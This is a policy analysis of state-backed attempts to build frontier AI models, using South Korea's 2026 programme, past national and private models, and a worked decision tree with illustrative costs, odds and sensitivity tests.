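The ministry originally planned to pick the finalists by the end of 2026, and some reports in early October still gave that date. Later coverage, including *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), puts the choice in February.

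Parliament voted before it could know much about the project. In October Ryu was still discussing a performance target with experts, and the ministry had not settled the ownership structure or the rules for choosing participants. At a parliamentary audit on 6 October, the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha asked who had decided on the project, and where. Bae answered that he had proposed it and discussed it with the finance authorities and the president's office. He added that the work was still at the ideas stage and that officials had not written up all the minutes, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의*.

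The vote doesn't commit the money, because the ministry can still reject every bid in February. It will know much more by then, so the tree's main decision point probably belongs at the choice of where to invest rather than at the vote. Refusing to invest would be awkward, though, after the president has promised the model and parliament has funded it.

### A target that moves

The 95 per cent target is harder to reach than it sounds. Suppose a team's model scores 80 per cent as high as the leader's. If the leader stood still, the team would have to improve its score by about 19 per cent to reach the target. If the leader improves by 25 per cent in the meantime, the team needs 48 per cent. In general, it has to multiply its score by

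0.95 × g / r

where r is its present share of the leader's score and g is the factor by which the leader improves. An analyst who estimates the odds from the present gap alone leaves out g.

The ministry blames a changed landscape, but some critics say it should have foreseen the change. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, replied that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the project began, and that "what was lacking was our strategy." He has a point, since the comparison with recent models shows that the ministry expected some progress. But Ryu also said in August that the gap had narrowed since the first stage. Apparently the teams were improving quickly, but the ministry was raising its standard faster.

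A percentage of a benchmark score is a poor measure of what a state wants, because a model can get a fair way through a task but rarely finish it, as Kimi K3 did in the July tests. Ryu himself now calls the 95 per cent standard vague. A decision tree needs a success condition that someone can check on a given date, such as a list of tasks the model must complete.

### Changing a stage instead of ending it

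By September 2026 the ministry had reason to doubt that the competition would meet its goal. The simple tree would have it continue or stop. Instead it kept the teams and the schedule and changed the purpose. Each finalist may now join the frontier project or develop its own model for industrial use. The decision therefore needs a third branch:

V = max[stop, continue as planned, change the purpose]

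The extra choice can only raise the programme's value if the government chooses well. In practice, it also lets a government avoid admitting failure. Adner and Levinthal worried about this in projects whose goals can change.

Bae defends the change by arguing that many industries need models suited to their own costs, speed and security, and often don't need a huge frontier model. He adds that stopping the competition would waste the skills and business links built up over the past year. He says the frontier project would meet a separate need by dealing with cyber threats and problems that older models could not solve. It would also keep Korea from becoming subordinate to other countries, an argument he was already making in The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026).

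Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that the tracks can stay separate. If the frontier project succeeds, he expects companies and public bodies to use its model, leaving little reason to continue the competition. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University notes that the competition was also originally meant to produce a frontier model. He wants the government to define its new goal, consider upgrading existing models, and avoid paying twice for data.

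The cost of chips partly supports the ministry's side. The ministry has promised each finalist 1,000 processors throughout 2027. A separate public chatbot service has a budget of 250 billion won, which officials say covers the rent of about 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips as well as other costs. Renting similar chips to keep the competition going should therefore cost no more than about that sum, roughly a twentieth of the frontier budget. The critics have a stronger case on data and engineers, because both tracks would need them and more money can't supply them quickly.

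The value of the industrial models will depend on who uses them. Ko Byoung-chul, a professor at Keimyung University, told 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*, that the government should be the first customer for Korean AI services, because startups need a sales record to win other buyers. That may be good industrial policy, but it makes the stopping value harder to estimate, because purchases that ministries make to support the firms are not good evidence that the models are useful. Sales to private companies that are free to choose would be better evidence.

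### Losers and overlapping stages

Ryu admits that the competition left eliminated companies with a stigma. He says the ministry knew from the start that this could happen but saw no other way to make do with scarce chips. In a decision tree, eliminating a company usually costs the state only what it has already spent. Here it also damages the company's reputation, which can hurt the state later if good firms avoid the next contest or lose engineers and investors.

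The frontier project may show how much the stigma of rejection deters firms. The ministry intends to open it to firms outside the competition, so companies it has already rejected may be able to bid. If Motif or Naver stays away, the stigma could be one reason and the requirement to find matching money another. Promises made at one stage can also limit whom the state can choose at the next. The ministry is considering whether to favour the finalists, and Ryu wants to respect their expectations without letting them distort how the ministry divides resources.

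The stages also overlap. An expert who had served as a judge in the competition complained to 이 that bidding for the frontier project would open in December, before the February evaluation, and confuse the participants. For the state, overlap is a problem mainly if it spends money before the results arrive. In the earlier pilot example, irrevocably committing a quarter of the main investment before the pilot's result would wipe out the programme's value, as would a one-in-four chance of refusing to stop. Korea's overlap has cost little so far, because an invitation to bid commits almost no money. That would change if the ministry ordered the 10,000 processors before choosing who will use them. 정 (2026), in *독파모 계속 간다···정부, 4.7조 프론티어AI와 '투트랙'*, writes that the plan is to concentrate these resources on a chosen developer, which is a good reason to choose the developer first.

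Overlapping the stages also saves time, which matters if the frontier moves quickly. Waiting until February even to invite bids would delay the project by months. A state should probably let its stages overlap where the early steps are cheap, but delay large purchases until it has the evidence.

### One programme and the odds

An analyst can use the South Korean programme for prices, dates and a realistic picture of how a government behaves between stages, but not yet to estimate the odds of success. The competition has not produced its finalists, and the frontier project has not chosen a developer. Even when complete, the programme will provide only one result, and a success in 2028 would be compatible with odds of either 20 or 80 per cent.

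Korea's advantages also make it an atypical example for other states. A boom in its chip industry is paying for the fund, and large companies with AI laboratories were ready to enter the competition. A country without these advantages would be less likely to succeed at the talent stage, which Korea mostly skipped.

It is also unclear how much the programme achieved. LG was building models before the ministry offered it any chips, and it might have reached much the same level by August 2026 with its own money. The value of a public programme is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and Korea's record covers only what happened. Naver and NC AI may offer a rough comparison if they keep releasing models without the ministry's support.

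## Past attempts: what the record says about the odds of success

To estimate the odds of success, an analyst has to look beyond South Korea to earlier attempts. The usual method is to start from the success rate of a reference class, a set of similar past projects. This works well when it is clear which projects are similar, but for a frontier attempt it isn't, and defensible choices of reference class give starting odds from 4 to 50 per cent.

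### National models so far

State-backed teams outside the United States and China have trained many base models from scratch. The table lists eight of these, from six states, and one model adapted from a foreign model. Few national models have a published score that allows a direct comparison with the frontier, so the last column compares computing instead.

| Model | State | Year | Parameters | From scratch? | Training operations | Compute relative to a leading model |
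|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | UAE | 2023 | 40 billion | Yes | 2.4 × 10²³ | 1/90 of GPT-4 |
| Falcon-180B | UAE | 2023 | 180 billion | Yes | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 1/6 of GPT-4 |
| SEA-LION v1 | Singapore | 2023 | 7 billion | Yes | 4 × 10²² | 1/500 of GPT-4 |
| LLM-jp-3 | Japan | 2024 | 172 billion | Yes | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 1/17 of Llama 3.1 405B |
| Falcon-H1 | UAE | 2025 | 34 billion | Yes | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1/100 of GPT-4.5 |
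| Param-1 | India | 2025 | 2.9 billion | Yes | Below 4 × 10²³ | Below 1/1,000 of GPT-4.5 |
| Apertus | Switzerland | 2025 | 70 billion | Yes | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 1/10 of GPT-5; 1/75 of Grok 4 |
| A.X K1 | South Korea | 2025–26 | 519 billion (33 billion active) | Yes | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1/33 of GPT-5; 1/250 of Grok 4 |
| K2-Think | UAE | 2025 | 32 billion | No, from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 | – | – |

The sizes and token counts come from Lu and colleagues, CNAS and the developers. The compute figures for the leading models come from Epoch AI, which marks those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative. For most of the national models, the number of operations is estimated as six times the active parameters times the training tokens. For Apertus, this rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the 6.74 × 10²⁴ that the Swiss team reported.

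All eight from-scratch teams finished a model, but none reached the frontier. None of the 21 from-scratch projects that CNAS had counted by June 2026 has reached it either. The gap is large where a direct score exists. Falcon-40B scores 103.5 and GPT-4 scores 126.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI dates both models to March 2023. This 22.5-point gap is nearly three times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

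Falcon-180B probably came closest to the frontier. Hugging Face, the company that hosted it, placed it between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when it came out in September 2023. Two years later, the Swiss team used nearly twice as many operations to train Apertus but was much further behind the largest training runs of the time.

Compute explains only part of the gap. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about half the operations that went into Apertus, and R1 came within three points of the best model of January 2025. According to Lu and colleagues, the Swiss team also wanted to show that a large model could respect the rights of data owners, which limited what it could train on. SEA-LION's first version was a proof of concept. These models are good evidence that a state can complete the base model stage, but they provide little evidence of what would happen if a state spent heavily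 on the next stage.

States that adapt foreign models should be counted separately. In January 2026, 40 national model projects disclosed how they were built. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a post by consensusdrift, one of the index's authors, reports that 17 started from scratch, 19 used an existing open-weight model and four did both. K2-Think used an existing model even though it is a flagship of the UAE's programme.

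A looser definition of success would include systems that depend on other countries' models. The Tokyo company Sakana AI says its Fugu Ultra system matches Anthropic's Mythos, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains that the system works by switching between publicly available models, including those of American laboratories. Fugu Ultra isn't a frontier model under national control, because it would lose much of its ability if those laboratories withdrew their models.

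### Private followers

Private companies have tried much harder to catch the leaders. The scores below are also from Epoch AI, and each gap is measured against the best model available on the release date.

| Developer | Model | Released | Score | Best score then | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | Large 2 | July 2024 | 127.6 | 130.0 | 2 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | May 2025 | 135.4 | 147.3 | 12 |
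| Meta (US) | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.1 | 130.0 | 1 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133.1 | 145.1 | 12 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 155.1 | 157.7 | 3 |
| xAI (US) | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.4 | 147.3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek (China) | R1 | January 2025 | 139.9 | 142.8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 153.5 | 7 |

Meta and xAI scored within one point of the best model and the other two scored within three, so either two or all four reached the frontier, depending on how close a model has to be. Because the scores are uncertain by several points, an analyst can't settle this by measuring more carefully and has to choose a definition.

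Staying close to the leader is harder than catching up. Within a year of nearly matching the leader, Meta and Mistral each released a model about 12 points behind it, though Mistral's was mid-sized. DeepSeek raised its best score by 22 points between May 2024 and December 2025, but its gap to the leader still grew from three points to seven.

The success rate of two in four is less encouraging than it looks, because both successful companies are American. xAI could buy chips without an export licence and recruit from laboratories in its own country. The list also includes only companies that people remember. Germany's Aleph Alpha stopped competing on large models in 2024, and most of the staff of the American startup Inflection left for Microsoft the same year. Including such companies would lower the success rate.

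Whether Chinese developers count as successes depends on the definition. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Under a strict definition, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax are five more failures. But each has released a model that scored about as high on the same index as the leaders had five to eight months earlier, so an analyst who counts anything within a year of the frontier would record five successes.

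The Chinese record is a doubtful guide for a middle power, because China has a far larger home market and many more engineers than any state in the first table. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) leaves out both China and the United States for this or a similar reason. The Chinese companies are still useful evidence of what skilled teams can do with restricted chips.

### How little a short record says

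Suppose ten comparable attempts have all failed. An analyst who began by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely (a uniform prior) should now expect the next attempt to succeed with probability

(successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2) = 1/12, or about 8 per cent.

The true rate could be much higher. If it were 26 per cent, ten failures in a row would still happen one time in 20. That rate is the 95 per cent upper bound, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n) for n attempts with no successes. The table applies both formulas to the classes above, using the strict definition of success.

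| What counts as an attempt | Attempts, all failed | Estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts, as an illustration | 10 | 8% | 26% |
| From-scratch models in the first table | 8 | 10% | 31% |
| States that backed them | 6 | 13% | 39% |
| From-scratch projects in the CNAS index | 21 | 4% | 13% |
| The same 21 and five Chinese developers | 26 | 4% | 11% |
| Falcon-180B alone | 1 | 33% | 95% |

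Two of the four private followers succeeded, which gives an estimate of 50 per cent. For the class of 26, the estimate rises from 4 to 21 per cent if the analyst counts any model within a year of the frontier as a success and none of the 21 national projects qualifies.

The larger classes give tighter bounds mostly because they include projects that never tried to match frontier models. For example, a 2.9-billion-parameter model for Hindi and English shouldn't count as a failure to match GPT-4.5, because that was never its aim. If Falcon-180B is the only state-backed model that came close to being a serious attempt, the record hardly constrains the odds.

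Some of the 21 projects also have no result yet. consensusdrift lists Japan, India, Germany and South Korea as pursuing from-scratch models aimed at the frontier. It is too early to count these as failures.

The formulas assume, too, that the attempts are independent, and they are not. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects that CNAS tracks disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. One decision in Washington could hurt many of them at once. A common rough correction replaces n attempts with

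n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the results of any two attempts. If ρ is 0.2, the 21 projects carry about as much information as four independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 13 per cent to about 51. The value of 0.2 is only a guess, but even modest dependence removes most of the apparent precision.

### When the chips come late

The compute stage has recorded cases but no success rate. CNAS labels each project as operational or in development. An analyst could calculate a rate by following every project from its announced opening date, but counting the current labels would be misleading because so many projects are new.

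Export rules can change faster than a state can build a cluster. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the American framework of January 2025 gave 18 close allies preferential access to chips and capped what most other countries could import. Of the six states in the first table, only Japan and South Korea were among the 18. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, so a government that had redesigned its cluster to fit the cap would have done so needlessly.

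The same rule would have barely affected the base model stage, but controls of this kind can rule out the frontier attempt. The standard cap allowed a country roughly 50,000 leading chips over about three years. Training Apertus took 4,096, and SK Telecom trained A.X K1 on no more than 1,536 in about 73 days. Woodward and Rogoyski assume that frontier training in 2026 uses clusters of 100,000 chips.

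Delay is more common than outright refusal. The UAE announced its large AI campus with the United States in May 2025, but the Commerce Department did not authorise the first big shipments to the Emirati company G42 until November. The UAE also had to accept American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. A six-month delay matters little to a state that wants a translation model, but it leaves a team working at the frontier five or six points behind on Epoch AI's index, where the best score rose by about 11 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026.

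Training on substitute chips can also fail. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's processors, and had gone back to Nvidia's to train it instead. If a team as experienced as DeepSeek's couldn't make the switch in time, a new national team should not count on doing so.

Sources disagree about the main bottleneck. CNAS has called chip production a binding constraint in 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an analysis in which power, capital and data are replacing chip supply as the limit. Both may be right for different buyers. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs 130 to 180 megawatts, which a state can't always find near a suitable site. From 2021, Ireland's grid operator effectively refused new data centre connections around Dublin for several years. A state that needs only 4,000 chips will have less trouble getting a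 grid connection but may still have to wait for chips.

Governments also cancel their own supercomputer projects. In August 2024 a new British government shelved an £800 million supercomputer planned for Edinburgh. In June 2025 the same government promised up to £750 million for one. A tree that includes only export bans and late deliveries at this stage omits the risk that a new government will cancel the project.

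### Bombs, drugs and bridges

Because the AI record is short, analysts may want to use a longer one from another field. Nuclear weapons programmes are a tempting choice because states ran them, other states tried to stop them, and researchers have counted them. In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017), Philipp Bleek counts 31 states that explored nuclear weapons, 17 that pursued them and 10 that acquired them. Other datasets use a different threshold between exploring and pursuing. Clinical trials and large public projects have even longer records.

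| Reference class | Measure of success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programmes | States that explored and went on to pursue | 17 of 31 (55%) |
| | States that pursued and went on to acquire | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Drug trials | Phase I to Phase II | 52.0% |
| | Phase II to Phase III | 28.9% |
| | Phase III to application | 57.8% |
| | Application to approval | 90.6% |
| | Phase I to approval | 7.9% |
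| Large projects | On budget | 47.9% |
| | On budget and on time | 8.5% |
| | On budget, on time and with the promised benefits | 0.5% |

The success rate of nuclear weapons projects has fallen over time. Jacques Hymans, in *Botching the Bomb* (2012), found that all seven states that launched dedicated projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten states that launched projects later, three succeeded, and they took about 17 years. The later success rate, 30 per cent, seems a better guide than the overall average for a state that starts late and under export controls. Hymans mostly blames bad management, especially rulers who interfered with their scientists, and that could happen in an AI programme too.

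The comparison with nuclear programmes fails because the AI frontier keeps moving. A nuclear programme could take 17 years and still succeed, since a bomb built to a 1945 design would still be a bomb today, but a state that took 17 years to match GPT-4 would not have frontier AI. The nuclear record therefore fits the base model stage better, where the target is more or less fixed. Even there, it may understate the odds of success, because a state can download and study another country's model, which nobody could do with a warhead.

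The drug figures come from *Clinical Development Success Rates 2011–2020*, a 2021 study by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (an industry group) and two partners. Drug development is structured like the tree, in that companies pay for cheap trials first and can stop after each one. It differs in that a drug's target disease doesn't improve every few months, as rival AI models do, and in that the record contains thousands of attempts, far more than exist for national AI programmes. There is also no reason to expect a base model to fail as often as a Phase II trial. An analyst can borrow the method of measuring each stage's success rate among the projects that reached it, but should not borrow the percentages.

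The figures for large projects come from *How Big Things Get Done* (Flyvbjerg and Gardner, 2023), which draws on more than 16,000 projects. Average overruns were 120 per cent for nuclear power stations, 73 per cent for information technology and 1 per cent for solar farms. Flyvbjerg and Gardner attribute much of this spread to how far builders can repeat a standard module. In the compute stage, a data centre full of identical racks should behave more like a solar farm, but its grid connection or a new power plant may not.

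About 18 per cent of information technology projects overran their budgets by more than half, and those projects overran by 447 per cent on average. The analyst should therefore give most branches of the tree a modest overrun and a few a ruinous one, rather than add 73 per cent to every budget.

None of these figures is the probability that a project will achieve its purpose. A railway can still carry trains if it opens three years late, but a frontier cluster delayed that long has missed the models it was meant to match. Lateness therefore counts as failure at the last stage, though it may be tolerable earlier.

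### Why stage odds do not simply multiply

Multiplying the four phase rates for drugs gives the correct overall success rate, 7.9 per cent, because each rate covers only the drugs that reached that phase. Rates that an analyst collects from separate sources usually cannot be multiplied in this way.

Take an export ban that comes before the compute stage with probability 0.3, and suppose it would sink everything after it. Without a ban the compute, base model and frontier stages succeed with odds of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. The chance of getting through all three is

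0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.23.

Now suppose the analyst estimates each stage separately and lowers each estimate to allow for a ban. The odds become 0.63, 0.63 and 0.28, and their product is 0.11, which is half the true odds because the analyst has counted one ban three times. An analyst who instead takes all three rates from programmes that faced no ban gets 0.32, which is too high because it leaves out the risk of a ban. All the from-scratch teams in the first table obtained the chips they used, so an analyst who relies on their record could easily make this second mistake.

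The remedy is to give the ban its own chance point and estimate the later stages separately for each outcome. If the ban could come at any time, it needs a chance point before each stage. In that case, a state that has received its chips is safer than before but still exposed, because Washington could block spare parts or the next order.

Success with smaller models can also carry over to the frontier less than it seems to. Lu and colleagues, some of whom built Apertus and SEA-LION, warn that open-source training software is good enough for smaller models but lags well behind commercial systems at frontier scale. A team could train a 70-billion-parameter model with open tools and find that little of its software works for a trillion-parameter one. Good results at the base model stage should therefore raise the odds of success at the frontier stage, but by less than if the two stages differed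 only in scale.

Talent also affects every stage. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, observe that state-linked companies can recruit from a worldwide pool that the government itself may not reach, while university networks need massive scale to compete with private firms for staff. If the team is weak, the state will probably buy the wrong machine, waste some of its computing time and then train a poor model on it. A decision tree that treats the stages as independent would miss that these three failures share a cause.

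### What experts expect

Experts are mostly pessimistic. Woodward and Rogoyski consider frontier training out of reach for states with little existing capability. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) uses the examples of India and the UAE to argue that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, though she doesn't think this means they must depend on the US or China.

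Like Leicht, these authors give no probabilities, so nobody can later check whether they were well calibrated. "Unrealistic" could mean a 1 per cent chance or a 15 per cent chance, and a decision tree needs a specific number. There is also some reason to discount the pessimism. Officials told Axios in June 2026 that China and Japan had closed in on the American leaders faster than intelligence agencies had anticipated, although Japan's part in this was Sakana's system, which uses other developers' models.

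An analyst filling in a tree now could start from the ranges below. Each range applies only if the earlier stages succeeded and no export ban is in force.

| Stage | Success means | Starting odds | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | A capable team forms and stays for two years | 50–90% | Judgement; nobody has counted the teams that broke up |
| Compute | Enough chips run within a year of the planned date | 50–80% | Judgement, from cases of delay and the record of large projects |
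| Base model | The team finishes a usable general model | 80–95% | National models, allowing for failures that nobody published |
| Frontier attempt | The model matches the best one at release | 4–33% | The 21 national projects at the low end, one serious attempt at the high end |

Multiplying the figures together gives an overall chance of success of between less than 1 per cent, using the low figures, and about 23 per cent, using the high ones. Most of that range comes from the frontier attempt, and building more base models of the present kind will hardly narrow it. A few well-funded attempts, including failed ones, would narrow it if the governments behind them published what they spent and how close they came.

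## A worked decision tree with illustrative numbers

The evidence on costs and odds is rough, but an analyst can use it to fill in a small tree and find out which inputs matter most. The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any particular country. All sums are in billions of dollars at present value, with future costs and benefits discounted to what they are worth today.

| Stage | Cost | Odds of success | Value if the state succeeds and stops | Value after failure |
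|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute | 4 | 0.7 | 2 | 0 |
| Base model | 2 | 0.6 | 6 | 2 |
| Frontier attempt | 40 | 0.15 | 400 | 6 |

To keep the tree small, any failure ends the programme.

**Talent.** A billion dollars would pay the staff of the Chinese developer Z.ai for about seven years, but fewer than three of the founders in Leicht's plan. The 40 for the frontier attempt therefore has to cover most of the senior hiring.

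**Compute.** Four billion buys a site of roughly 90 to 130 megawatts at Epoch AI's prices, or about 14,000 processors at the price South Korea has budgeted. If the state stops after this stage, the machine is worth half its cost.

**Base model.** Two billion is far more than a modest model needs. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of Brazil and Mexico, puts the cost of training a usable model at $8–14 million on H100 chips and $19–32 million on older A100s. The larger budget leaves room for experiments, expensive data and a much bigger model. The 0.6 probability of success is below the 80–95 per cent suggested by past national models, because success here means a model good enough to build a frontier attempt on. The value of 6 covers both the model and the machine. Investors valued the French developer Mistral at $14 billion, according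 to Fortune (2026), but Mistral also has products and customers.

**Frontier attempt.** Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is about $50 billion. The prize is set at 400, less than half of Anthropic's valuation in May 2026, because a latecomer would have fewer customers. It also includes the value the state places on independence.

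### Rolling back the tree

The calculation starts with a state that already has a good base model. If it attempts the frontier, it can expect

−40 + 0.15 × 400 + 0.85 × 6 = 25.1

Stopping would leave it with 6, so it should make the attempt. The 25.1 then becomes the prize for success at the base model stage, which is worth

−2 + 0.6 × 25.1 + 0.4 × 2 = 13.86

This beats the 2 from stopping with a machine. For a state with a team but no machine, buying compute is worth

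−4 + 0.7 × 13.86 + 0.3 × 0 = 5.70

and for a state with nothing, paying for talent is worth

−1 + 0.8 × 5.70 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.56

The state should start, since not starting is worth 0. But the average conceals how the programme usually ends:

| How the programme ends | Probability | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| No capable team | 20.0% | −1 |
| Chips fail to arrive in time | 24.0% | −5 |
| Poor base model | 22.4% | −5 |
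| Frontier attempt falls short | 28.6% | −41 |
| Frontier model | 5.0% | +353 |

The state loses money in about 19 cases out of 20, so the argument for starting depends entirely on the gain in the remaining one. Expected value is a weaker guide for a state, which runs its programme once, than for a bank choosing a rule for thousands of debtors. A finance ministry that could not absorb a loss of 41 might reasonably refuse to start.

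Expected spending is 18.8, of which 13.4 goes on a frontier attempt that the state makes only a third of the time. If the state committed all 47 at the start, the programme would be worth −24.7 at the same odds. Staging saves 28.2 on average by avoiding later spending when an early stage fails, which is enough to make the programme's value positive. Outside AI, *Valuation of R and D Projects Using Options Pricing and Decision Analysis* describes a method that Westinghouse's research centre piloted on 13 early projects, and found that counting the freedom to stop could radically change which research gets funded.

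If the government has probability h of paying for every stage regardless of results, the programme is worth 3.56 − 28.24h. This value falls to zero when h is about one in eight, and above that the programme is not worth starting.

### The odds of reaching the frontier

With odds p, a frontier attempt is worth 394p − 34. The rest of the tree then gives:

| Frontier odds | Best course for a state with nothing | Value of programme |
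|---|---|---|
| 4% | Do not start | 0 |
| 10% | Do not start | 0 |
| 12.3% | Indifferent | 0 |
| 15% | Start | 3.6 |
| 20% | Start | 10.2 |
| 33% | Start | 27.4 |

The threshold falls as the state progresses. A state should have odds above 12.3 per cent before starting from nothing, 11.6 per cent before buying compute with a team in place, and 10.2 per cent before attempting the frontier with a base model. At odds of 11 per cent, a state with a base model should continue, but a state with nothing should not start.

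The record of past attempts supports estimates from about 4 to 33 per cent. All these thresholds fall within that range, so an analyst can't use that record alone to advise a government on whether to start.

Uncertainty can be a reason to start if the early stages reduce it. Suppose the true odds are either 4 or 20 per cent, with equal probability. The average is 12 per cent, just too low, and a state that learned nothing more would expect to lose 0.4. But if the state finds out which is true before it pays the 40, it can stop with its base model if the odds are 4 per cent and go on if they are 20. The programme is then worth 3.7. Roberts and Weitzman described this effect, though a state would probably learn less than this about its frontier odds from a finished base model.

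### Which inputs matter most

The analyst can test every input the same way, by changing it, holding the others fixed and rolling back the tree again. The table ranks the inputs by how much the programme's value changes as each varies across a plausible range. The value is set to zero wherever the state would do better not to start.

| Input | Value used | Range tried | Value of programme | Break-even |
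|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | 400 | 14 to 965 | 0 to 32.0 | 329 |
| Frontier odds | 15% | 4% to 33% | 0 to 27.4 | 12.3% |
| Frontier cost | 40 | 500 to 7 | 0 to 14.6 | 50.6 |
| Compute cost | 4 | 7.5 to 0.14 | 0.8 to 6.6 | 8.5 |
| Base model odds | 60% | 60% to 95% | 3.6 to 8.1 | 32% |
| Worth of base model and machine | 6 | 2 to 14 | 2.4 to 5.8 | None |
| Compute odds | 70% | 50% to 80% | 1.3 to 4.7 | 38% |
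| Talent cost | 1 | 3 to 0.13 | 1.6 to 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Talent odds | 80% | 50% to 90% | 1.9 to 4.1 | 18% |
| Base model cost | 2 | 2 to 0.05 | 3.6 to 4.7 | 8.4 |
| Worth of machine alone | 2 | 0 to 4 | 3.1 to 4.0 | None |

The prize ranges from Mistral's valuation to Anthropic's. The frontier cost ranges from that of South Korea's project, including private money, to that of Leicht's coalition. The low end of the frontier cost is optimistic because South Korea is aiming slightly behind the frontier. Compute ranges from 4,096 chips without servers to a quarter of a gigawatt. Talent ranges from two years of MiniMax's staff bill to a team that includes founders at Leicht's prices. Several of the other ranges are based on judgement.

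The top three inputs all belong to the frontier attempt. Each extra 100 on the prize adds 5.0 to the programme's value, and a prize 18 per cent smaller than assumed would reduce that value to zero. If the attempt cost 50 instead of the assumed 40, the programme would be worth only 0.2. OpenAI has committed about 50 to compute this year, and Brookings expects five American technology companies to make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026, which suggests that 40 may be too low.

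The decision to start is much less sensitive to the cost of talent than to the value of a frontier model. Each extra billion spent on the team reduces the programme's value by exactly one billion, so the state should still start even if the team costs four times as much as assumed. A government should therefore examine its estimate of the model's value more closely than salaries.

The worth of a base model ranks low only because the state in this tree plans to go on to a frontier attempt. If the odds of reaching the frontier were too poor to justify an attempt, or the state had ruled one out, starting the programme would lose 2.9 on average. The model and machine together would then have to be worth 14.5 to justify the programme, slightly more than Mistral is worth.

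A state that wants only a base model should use a smaller tree. Suppose it pays 0.3 for talent, 0.2 for a machine and 0.1 for the model, keeps the same odds for talent and compute, and has a 90 per cent chance of finishing the model. If the machine is worth 0.1 when the model fails, the programme breaks even when a good model and the machine are together worth about 1. That is still a lot for a model the state may give away, but it is a much easier target.

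### Odds that move together

Changing one input at a time understates how fragile the result is. Kamiński, Jakubczyk and Szufel (2017), in *A framework for sensitivity analysis of decision trees*, propose changing all the probabilities at once and finding the smallest change that could overturn the best strategy. In this tree, that change is about 2.4 percentage points. If all four probabilities are that much lower than assumed, the state should not start the programme, and nobody can estimate the probabilities for a national AI programme that precisely.

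Kamiński and colleagues also consider trees in which changing one probability forces a change in another. The base model stage shows how much this can matter.

An analyst who looks at the record of finished national models might raise the base model odds from 60 to 90 per cent, and that change alone would raise the programme's calculated value to 7.4, about twice what it was before. But suppose the odds rose only because the analyst now counts mediocre models as successes, and that a state with a mediocre model has no chance at the frontier. The frontier odds after a "success" must then fall from 15 to 10 per cent, since 0.6 × 0.15 equals 0.9 × 0.10. With both changes, the state should not start the programme.

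Only the test after the base model has changed. Under the lenient test, the state spends 40 on hopeless attempts that the stricter test stopped. South Korea's August evaluation, which rewarded usability as well as raw ability, carries this risk.

### What the simple tree leaves out

**A moving frontier** lowers the programme's value. The 40 must be the cost when the state reaches the last stage, not today's cost. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that leading-edge costs grow by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. At a factor of 2.4, a cost of 40 passes the break-even level of 50.6 in a little over three months. Using today's cost for an attempt several years away would badly overstate the programme's value.

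The prize also loses value over time. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to become widely available in less than a year. The prize of 400 must therefore be net of the cost of staying at the frontier. If it is not, and staying there requires two more payments of 40, the prize falls to 320 and the state should not start.

The option to wait cannot lower the tree's value, but it makes starting today harder to justify. Suppose other countries' results will show within a year whether the chance of reaching the frontier is 4 or 26 per cent, with each equally likely. A state that starts now will have paid only for talent by then, so it loses 1 in the bad case. In the good case it has a programme worth 18.1, for an average of 8.6. A state that waits avoids the loss in the bad case, which raises its average to 9.1 if the delay does not reduce the programme's value.

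But delay probably raises the cost. Leicht expects his $500 billion estimate to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, according to a podcast summary by Tom Reed. If the frontier attempt's cost of 40 rose proportionally, it would reach 56 after a year, and waiting would be worth only 6.4. In this example, waiting is the better choice only if it adds less than about 3 to that cost.

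**Rivals' reactions** mostly lower the programme's value, and their timing matters. Leicht suspects that Washington would tolerate a project it expected to fail, then reconsider once the project began to succeed. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that Washington blocks the chips needed for the frontier attempt. If the ban would come before the state pays the 40, the state can stop with its base model, and the programme is still worth 2.3. If it would come after the state has paid, the frontier attempt's chance of success falls from 15 to 12 per cent, and the programme is not worth starting.

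Some reactions would help the state. Leicht thinks the United States might offer a close ally data centre investment and a broad exemption from export controls in return for leaving a rival project. Such an offer would raise the value of stopping. A state could start a programme partly to attract one, though the offer may never come.

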